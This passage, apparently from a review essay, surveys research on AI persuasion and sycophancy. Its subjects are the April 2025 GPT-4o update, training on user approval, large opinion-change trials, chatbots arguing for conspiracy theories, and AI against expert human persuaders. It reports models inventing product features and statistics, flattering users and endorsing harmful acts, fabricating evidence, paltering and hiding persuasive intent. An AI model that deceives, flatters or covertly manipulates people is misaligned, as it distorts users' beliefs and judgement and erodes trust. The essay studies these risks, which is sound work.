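| Elections (disinformation) | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections (disinformation) | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media (disinformation) | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media (disinformation) | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The models had instructions to stay truthful, yet five of the six rates rose. One pitch for a watch case described a "soft and flexible silicone material" that was not in the product description. A post about a bombing in Pakistan raised the death toll from 78 to 80.

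The headline figures from this study need careful interpretation. El and Zou report that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, but disinformation remained uncommon, rising from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts. Their best-known sales result pairs a 6.3% gain with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training runs. The version of Llama that gained 6.3 points misrepresented products in 2.41% of its pitches, up from 2.28%, a difference within the variation between repeated checks. The "increase in sales" is also a share of contests won against the untrained model, and the simulated customers made no purchases.

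The link between winning and deceiving also depends on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated people described only by traits such as age, education and income. The trained models won by similar or larger margins. On average, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18% and populist rhetoric in campaign statements by 19%. But election disinformation did not change on average, and posts encouraging harmful behaviour became slightly rarer. Training for appeal made these models more deceptive in several cases, but the study doesn't show that success in a market always comes with more deception.

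### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users and, by OpenAI's own account, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

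OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the change in training. The company combines many reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and incorporated more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

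OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated tests generally gave good results, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the update and seemed to like it, but some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over these testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The trial with users could hardly have exposed the fault, because users give a model good ratings for flattering them.

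OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' judgement, sometimes let volunteers try a model first, and announce even minor updates. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that users later regret, but not influence that leaves them satisfied in the long term.

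### What sycophancy does to users' judgement

The update was an extreme case of a common tendency. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models from that period, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than human advisers.

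One of their tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had ruled against the writer in every post the researchers chose, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. On statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the endorsement rate was 47%. These rates exclude replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. Such replies were the majority in the tests of general advice and harmful acts, so the models endorsed less than 47% of all the harmful acts in the test.

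Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where most people would have blamed them, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had made the chatbot either about as sycophantic as commercial models or not sycophantic.

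After talking to the sycophantic chatbot about their own quarrel, people rated themselves about one point (roughly 25%) more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did. They were also about half a point (10%) less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, where feeling in the right rose by 43% and 62% and willingness to make amends fell by 21% and 28%. Whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical made no detectable difference to either outcome, and neither did whether participants believed that a person had written it. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective.

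The experiments always compared a chatbot or reply that took the user's side with one that didn't, so part of the difference they measured may come from the critical advice making people more contrite. Participants were also asked straight afterwards what they would do, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. Even so, the third experiment concerned real quarrels, and a single conversation changed how people judged them.

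These experiments also explain why training on ratings would make a model sycophantic. Participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated the quality of its replies about 9% higher. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the replies that had left people surer of themselves and less willing to make amends.

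### How far small models and simulated users can stand in for products

Much of the training evidence comes from models far smaller than commercial ones. Williams and colleagues found the same kinds of behaviour in Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the results aren't limited to one small model. A larger model might find manipulative tactics more easily, but it might also be better able to earn its ratings honestly, as the repaired question-answering experiment suggests.

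Simulated users are a more serious limitation. They can't walk away from a chatbot, feel the effects of bad advice a week later or look up a product and find that it isn't made of silicone as advertised. El and Zou acknowledge that real audiences may punish fabrication in ways that simulated ones could not. They also tested one trained model on people, who preferred its product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost the same figure as for simulated customers. The gain in appeal therefore carried over to people for one model and one task, but the false claims may not have caused it, since only a small fraction of the pitches contained any.

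Williams and colleagues argue that their result with gameable users matters as long as a small share of real users would reward harmful replies. This is plausible for people who want encouragement for a bad decision. It is less certain that a product could learn to identify those people. The simulated users came with descriptions written to differ, whereas real users vary in how much they reveal about themselves. A chatbot that remembers past conversations would have far more information about them, though. Training on ratings from paid raters is safer in this respect, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

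A product's training also contains more safeguards than these experiments did. OpenAI's primary reward signal had been restraining sycophancy until the update weakened that signal, while the models in the basic experiments were trained on approval from a single source. The rates of bad behaviour measured in the laboratory therefore can't be applied to products. The GPT-4o episode is better evidence that the problem can occur in practice, but it isn't a controlled experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish figures for how much each contributed.

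These studies provide little evidence about training over long conversations, where theory predicts the strongest incentive to change what users want. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce more harm than it had with one or two steps. The OpenAI episode shows that a company may fail to notice even a widespread change. OpenAI's trials with users relied on aggregate measures such as overall ratings and usage, so a model that had learned to exploit 2% of its users, and got better ratings from them as a result, would have looked like an improvement.

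## Experiments on how far a chatbot can change opinions

The training experiments relied mainly on simulated users, so they show what a model can learn but not how much it changes real people's opinions. To measure that, researchers randomly assign some people to talk with a chatbot instructed to argue for a position, and others to a control group.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest trials of this kind, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. The team, which included researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested 19 language models on 707 British political issues between December 2024 and May 2025. The paper's first version counted 76,977 participants. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, gives more than 42,000, perhaps because some people took part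 more than once.

Each participant rated their agreement with three statements about an issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. They then exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for an assigned side, and rated the statements again. Participants needed only two rounds to be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven rounds and nine minutes.

On average across conditions, the chatbot shifted opinions by 9.4 points compared with the control group, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with its position. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved opinions by a little over 10 points, while 200-word arguments written by the same models moved them by about 7. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

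### What made some chatbots more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models and their instructions to find out which changes mattered most.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in the model's initial training | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 points |
| Picking each reply with a reward model (open-source models) | 2.3 points |
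| Picking each reply with a reward model (commercial models) | 0.6 points |
| Training on examples of successful conversations | 0.3 points (could be chance) |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of simply to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 points |

Persuasiveness increased with model size most clearly among open-source models that the researchers had post-trained identically. Among commercial models, size was not reliably linked to persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), although both are thought to be larger. It also did better than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was probably the same size. OpenAI's post-training must account for most of that difference, but the company's methods aren't public, so outsiders can't tell which change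 was responsible.

For their own post-training, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations with people to predict changes of opinion instead of approval. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and used the one the reward model scored as most likely to shift the person's opinion. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with modest resources could build persuasive chatbots this way and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. But their reward model was a version of GPT-4o, and someone copying the method would also need a large collection of conversations with measured results.

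Each chatbot received instructions to use one of eight strategies. Presenting facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing (drawing out someone's views at length before arguing) and moral reframing (tying the argument to the listener's moral values) did worse than the bare instruction, despite their good reputations among political campaigners.

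### Claim density and the loss of accuracy

Because the fact-based strategy succeeded, the researchers measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims, true or false, that a persuader makes in a conversation. "Crime fell by 12% last year" counts as a claim, but "everyone deserves to feel safe" doesn't. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its totals closely matched those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

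Strategies that produced more claims also persuaded more, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. Differences in claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion between the experimental conditions. This figure is based on group averages, so it doesn't show how much claim density explains differences between individuals. The evidence that the claims themselves persuaded people is indirect, because the researchers randomised the instructions rather than the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence could also change a chatbot's tone or the length of its replies.

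A second model with access to web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims. It rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive usually made them less accurate:

- With instructions to use facts, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.
- For GPT-4.5, the same instructions reduced the figure from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.
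- The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's.
- Picking replies with the reward model cost the open-source models 2.2 percentage points.

The instructions asked these chatbots for high-quality facts and did not tell them to lie. A model that has to produce two dozen facts in a short conversation may run out of good ones and start making doubtful claims.

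The data don't show that the false claims made the chatbots persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." Conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. They also told one large Llama model to fabricate information, which did not make it more persuasive. That was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

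Finally, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, given the chatbot, instructions and training involved. These shifted opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed. They contained 22 claims each, of which six or seven (30%) were inaccurate. The average across the trials was 5.6 claims, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

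### Candidates in three elections

People may be more attached to a favourite candidate than to a view on housing policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), with chatbots that argued for a candidate before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. According to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), more than 2,300 people in the American trial exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbot was instructed to be respectful, keep to the facts and tailor its arguments to the person's stated political preferences.

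These conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points in her favour, and the average shift in Canada and Poland was about ten points. A similar trial on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced double-digit shifts. The shifts on Trump and Harris may have been smaller because Americans had heard about them for years and had little left to learn, but the trials weren't designed to test this.

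Vargiu and Nai contrast these results with a realistic estimate that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. The comparison is inexact because someone can rate a candidate three points higher and still vote for the opponent.

The chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policies than personalities. Among 27 rhetorical strategies, supplying facts was again one of the best predictors of success, while emotional appeals were rarer and less persuasive. Because the models chose their strategies during the conversation, these results about strategies are weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned instructions. Most claims were accurate, but chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, across countries and models.

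### Arguing against conspiracy theories, and for them

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with a chatbot could reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. One hopeful reading was that chatbots are more persuasive when arguing for true claims, since these usually have better evidence behind them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) by having chatbots argue for and against conspiracy theories.

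Researchers asked 3,996 American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate how likely it was to be true. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, and the participants rated its likelihood again. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory with fabricated evidence. The researchers compared ratings from before and after the conversation because earlier work had found almost no change among people who talked to a chatbot about something unrelated.

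| Chatbot | Belief after it argued for the theory | Belief after it argued against | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to argue truthfully | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

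When GPT-4o was free to lie, it changed people's belief in a theory by about the same amount on average whether it argued for the theory or against it. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. But large shifts were more common when the model argued against a theory. Of the people who talked to the unsafeguarded model, 16% moved at least 40 points when it argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The model convinced many people that a theory might have some truth to it, but rarely turned a doubter into a firm believer.

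The researchers gave explicit permission to invent evidence to the three newest models in the table and to a fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When told to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and declined to take part in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people GPT-5.2 was meant to convince. A capable model can therefore resist such instructions, but GPT-5.2's competitors from the same period mostly didn't.

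Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and left its ability to debunk them roughly intact. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which it failed to argue for the theory, often because listing accurate facts led it to argue against the theory instead. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect. It could still mislead people by paltering, which means emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out context or placing true statements side by side so that they imply something false. For example, a chatbot could argue for the aircraft theory by describing real government experiments with cloud seeding without explaining what ordinary vapour trails are.

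Corrections worked well. After a second conversation in which a chatbot rebutted the false claims, people who had talked to the unsafeguarded model believed the theory 5.8 points less than they had at the start. But this correction came immediately and addressed the exact falsehoods they had heard. Someone misled by a chatbot outside an experiment is unlikely to get a similar correction.

Costello and colleagues also asked participants in the final experiment to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would share it. Arguments against the theory reduced the share of people willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that share by 9 points at most, which could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect.

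People who trusted AI more changed their minds more readily in both directions, while frequent users were more resistant. Political views, religiosity and age made no reliable difference.

### Does it help to know the person?

Hackenburg and colleagues found that information about the person added only 0.4 points. Other researchers have reported that personalisation matters much more.

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested advertising and appeals matched to people's psychology. In one experiment, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements for opposite personalities, such as one for enthusiastic extraverts and one for quiet, reserved people. The 120 participants indicated which advertisement in each pair they found more effective, then took a personality test. More extraverted people leaned towards the extravert's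 advertisement, and results were similar for openness and conscientiousness but not for agreeableness. The pattern recurred, with smaller effects, in a sample of 471 people. Telling participants that an AI had written the advertisements to suit different personalities made no detectable difference.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) assigned 900 Americans to argue for or against a proposition, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, in a live debate with either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents, both human and AI, received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. People who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human without it.

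This 81% combines two changes, from a human to GPT-4 and from no personal information to some, though news reports often treat it as the effect of personalisation. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22% over a human opponent, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of personalisation is the ratio of the two, 1.81 / 1.22, or about 1.49. This was narrowly statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), with only 150 debates in each of the two groups. The human opponents were ordinary online workers with a few minutes per turn, not skilled persuaders like those tested in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

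| Trial | What the model knew | What participants did | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | One end of a personality trait | Compared two advertisements | Advertisement for the opposite trait | Preferred the match on three of four traits |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | Debated in short, timed turns | GPT-4 without the facts | Odds of agreement about 49% higher |
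| Hackenburg and colleagues | Prior opinion, reasons for it and, in some studies, demographic facts | Chatted for about nine minutes | The same kind of chatbot without the information | 0.4 points out of 100 |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the trials compared different things. In the iPhone experiment, people chose between an advertisement meant for them and one meant for their opposite. A badly matched message may do worse than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared donation appeals matched to the reader, appeals matched to somebody else and generic appeals. The mismatched appeals did worst in both experiments, but the matched ones beat the generic ones in only one. People could therefore prefer matched advertisements to mismatched ones even if the matched ones worked no better than a good generic advertisement.

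The iPhone experiment also measured which advertisement people thought was better, and this may not predict what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes charity experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations.

The length of the conversation could explain much of the gap between the debates and the British trials. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose a few arguments, and knowing the person's background would help it choose well. They found no meaningful difference in writing style between the personalised and ordinary versions and suspect that the choice of issues mattered. A chatbot that makes many claims over nine minutes has less need to choose. It also learns about the person from their replies, so even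 the "unpersonalised" chatbots in the British trials could adapt. No trial has tested this explanation by varying conversation length and personal information together.

Some of the apparent effect may also come from weak comparisons. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes three political experiments in which personalisation looked like the most effective strategy when the researchers analysed the results afterwards. The advantage did not hold up in a fourth experiment, which included people who had received no personalised answers.

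Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. For long political conversations, the British trials provide the best current estimate, a small benefit, because they were much larger than the others and compared similar chatbots with and without personal information. The benefit could still be larger in other settings. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed with critics that their earlier null result did not show personalisation to be ineffective, since they had tested one model with one way of prompting it. None of these trials gave a chatbot months of someone's private conversations, as an assistant with a memory might have.

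### Paid volunteers who pay attention

Random assignment is the main strength of these trials. When two groups differ only in whether they talked to a persuasive chatbot, a difference in their later opinions must come from the conversation or from chance. Researchers can't establish cause from chat logs, because people who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot may already be changing their minds.

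The participants were mostly adults who take online surveys for money. They gave the chatbot their attention, and no rival campaign answered it. Outside a trial, people can close the window, and many would never start a political conversation with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues regard this as perhaps the most important limit on their results, and Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them.

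People may also be more suspicious when they know who is behind a chatbot. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT's attempts to correct misconceptions about economics were less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. A campaign's chatbot would probably face the same distrust.

Participants might also say they changed their minds only because they can tell that the researchers want them to. Costello and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because people who wanted to please the researchers would also have said they were willing to share posts supporting the theory, and mostly they didn't.

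Influence outside the laboratory could also be stronger than in these trials. Participants talk for a few minutes to a chatbot they have never used, so the trials cannot measure the effect of trust built over months of use.

### How much of this was manipulation?

Measuring how far opinions shift doesn't show whether a good argument or a lie shifted them. The British trials somewhat support the view that chatbots persuade by rational means, because facts worked better than stories or appeals to moral values. But the trials compared the honest-looking, fact-heavy style only with other respectable styles. None of the eight strategies involved guilt, threats or false urgency, so the results don't show that those tactics fail.

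Rational persuasion also requires people to be able to check the reasons they are given. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and hardly anyone could check that many while typing replies. Costello and colleagues argue that people respond to anything that looks like a fact because they cannot verify it mid-conversation. A participant who changed their mind may have weighed the evidence or just been impressed by how much of it there was.

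The conspiracy experiments give direct evidence about deception. The researchers permitted the chatbots to lie, and the chatbots did. On average, the chatbots moved some people towards mostly false theories about as far as they moved others away.

Whether other cases count as manipulation depends on the definition. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the election trials knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the attempt wasn't hidden, but if they believed a false claim, its falsity was. The reward model in the British trials chose whichever reply it predicted would shift opinion most, regardless of whether the reply was true or gave the person a good reason. On Klenk's indifference view, anyone who used this method would be manipulating people even in conversations where every claim was accurate. Paltering is harder to excuse on any definition, and harder to catch,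 because a fact-checker who examined the claims one at a time would find nothing wrong.

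## Experiments that set AI against skilled human persuaders

The trials described so far mostly compared chatbots with control groups or with other chatbots. They show that talking to a chatbot changes opinions, but a good human advocate might change them more. If so, AI would make persuasion cheaper without making it more effective.

Early comparisons between models and people gave mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) describes some studies in which models matched or beat human writers and others in which they did worse. The meta-analysis pooled seven studies and found no significant difference overall, according to Linch's *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026). Many of the human opponents in this research were ordinary online workers with little reason to try hard. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing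 large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with experts, but it used written messages, which give neither side a chance to answer objections.

### Paid persuaders in a quiz

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who were paid when they succeeded. Participants took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some took it alone, and others discussed each question in a live chat with either another participant or Claude. For each question, the researchers told the persuader to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one, without telling the quiz taker. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader had argued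 for.

| Persuader | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, so Claude was better than the human persuaders both at helping people and at misleading them. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 also misled people more often than the human persuaders had, but it had no clear advantage when arguing for the right answer. This comparison is weaker because the researchers reused the human results from the first study.

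On the first question of the quiz, people were about 13 percentage points more likely to go along with Claude than with a human persuader, but this gap narrowed by about one point per question. It narrowed mainly on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. People who had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Human persuaders lost no influence in the same situation. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people learn to distrust an AI system when they know enough to recognize when it is wrong.

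### Tournament winners, debaters and canvassers

The persuaders in the quiz had an incentive but no special skill. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much more skilled persuaders to compete with AI in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (later retitled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). They ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

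The first three experiments followed the design of the British trials described earlier. Participants rated a policy position before and after a conversation that lasted a median of 14 minutes, without knowing whether they were talking to an AI or a person. A control group talked with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders were leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and were told to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in the British trials.

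| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Shift against control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth, no preparation | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 laypeople selected by tournament | £24 an hour, prizes and bonuses, four days' notice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, prizes and bonuses, three weeks' notice, about eight paid hours of research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
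| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes, a week's notice | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The tournament began with 1,154 online workers and had four rounds over three weeks. Roughly the top tenth went on to face the AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the ten policy positions that every group argued for. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

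The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 points on average, roughly 50% more than the debaters did. The four best persuaders in a group won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Debaters and tournament winners also received a bonus for each conversation, which rose with their effectiveness relative to the AI and averaged about £8. Lack of effort is thus an unlikely explanation for the result.

An average could hide a few exceptional people, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two experiments. The best, a debater, reached 9.9 points, compared with an AI average of 13.9 in those experiments. Nobody came closer partly because the statistical method pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average to allow for the small number of conversations. Without this adjustment, a few people appeared to beat the AI, but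 fewer than would be expected by chance if everyone had been exactly as good as the AI.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

The researchers then tried to close the gap from both sides. They invited 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

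Afterwards, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made about half as many factual claims again. Their average effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. Compared with the AI in the same experiment, they had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and trailed by 4.1 after it. (The 4.6 in the table instead uses the AI's average across three experiments.)

For the other side of the test, the researchers slowed down the AI. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers delayed the slowed-down AI's replies by about 92 seconds and told it to keep them as short as the debaters' messages. Because models follow word limits only loosely, the researchers set a new target each day:

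target = (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the planned data already collected. If the debaters averaged 50 words and the model had averaged 60 by the halfway point, its target for the rest would be (50 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 40 words.

With these limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI beat the slowed-down version by 4.2 points. Its lead over the best human persuaders therefore seems to come from how much it can write in the time, rather than from better arguments or wording. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. Even the slowed-down AI was about twice as persuasive as the random laypeople had been.

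### The number of claims, true or false

Slowing down the AI cut the number of fact-checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The earlier British trials had linked claim density to persuasion. Here, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and human persuaders was small and could have been due to chance.

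People's ratings of their partners fit this explanation. When the AI had to be brief and slow, their ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their enjoyment and their sense of being understood fell only about half as much. Human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. As in the earlier trials, though, the evidence about claims is indirect. It doesn't show whether each claim persuades a little or whether a long list makes the case look strong.

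Liu and colleagues had suggested a different explanation. In the quiz, Claude used more words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", than the human persuaders did, and this partly accounted for its success. In the later experiments, AI systems used fewer such words than people and still won, so a confident tone can't be the general explanation.

The total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so counting only the accurate ones leaves out part of what was changing people's minds.

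People rarely noticed their partner's false claims. Afterwards, they rated how far their partner had "lied or made things up", and Hackenburg and colleagues compared these ratings with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People's sense that they had learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

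The quiz takers grew warier of an AI that argued for wrong answers, but mainly when they were already sure of the right one. Few people know the details of a policy that well, so asking them whether they felt deceived is a poor way to find out whether they were. The number of false claims people heard depended on the model, because some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

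### Getting people to sign and to give

People can change their opinions without acting on them. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both opinions and actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A model talked with some participants about a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform or the treatment of pigs. The control group had a non-political conversation. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition.

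The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave the organisation 8p more from a bonus of between 50p and £4.

The first experiment tested 15 versions of the persuasive conversation, combining five models with three kinds of instruction. The versions that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that won the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second experiment, which compared eight strategies, the correlation was 0.18. Both correlations could be due to chance, but with so few versions, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate relationship. A standard 95% confidence interval for the first correlation is about −0.47 to 0.55.

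Other results give better evidence that changing people's opinions and getting them to act require different strategies. In the second experiment, presenting facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would sign raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but they increased signing mostly among people who did. People who already agree with a petition have little need for more facts but may need encouragement to sign it.

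Some of these strategies were closer to manipulation than anything in the earlier British trials. One led people through a series of increasingly specific commitments, so that refusing to sign at the end would seem inconsistent. Another asked them to imagine regretting doing nothing. The researchers also told the models to hide that they were trying to persuade, which makes the influence covert in Susser and colleagues' sense. All the strategies increased signing, but the best one did only 7.5 points better than plain facts about the issue, so most of the effect didn't depend on pressure.

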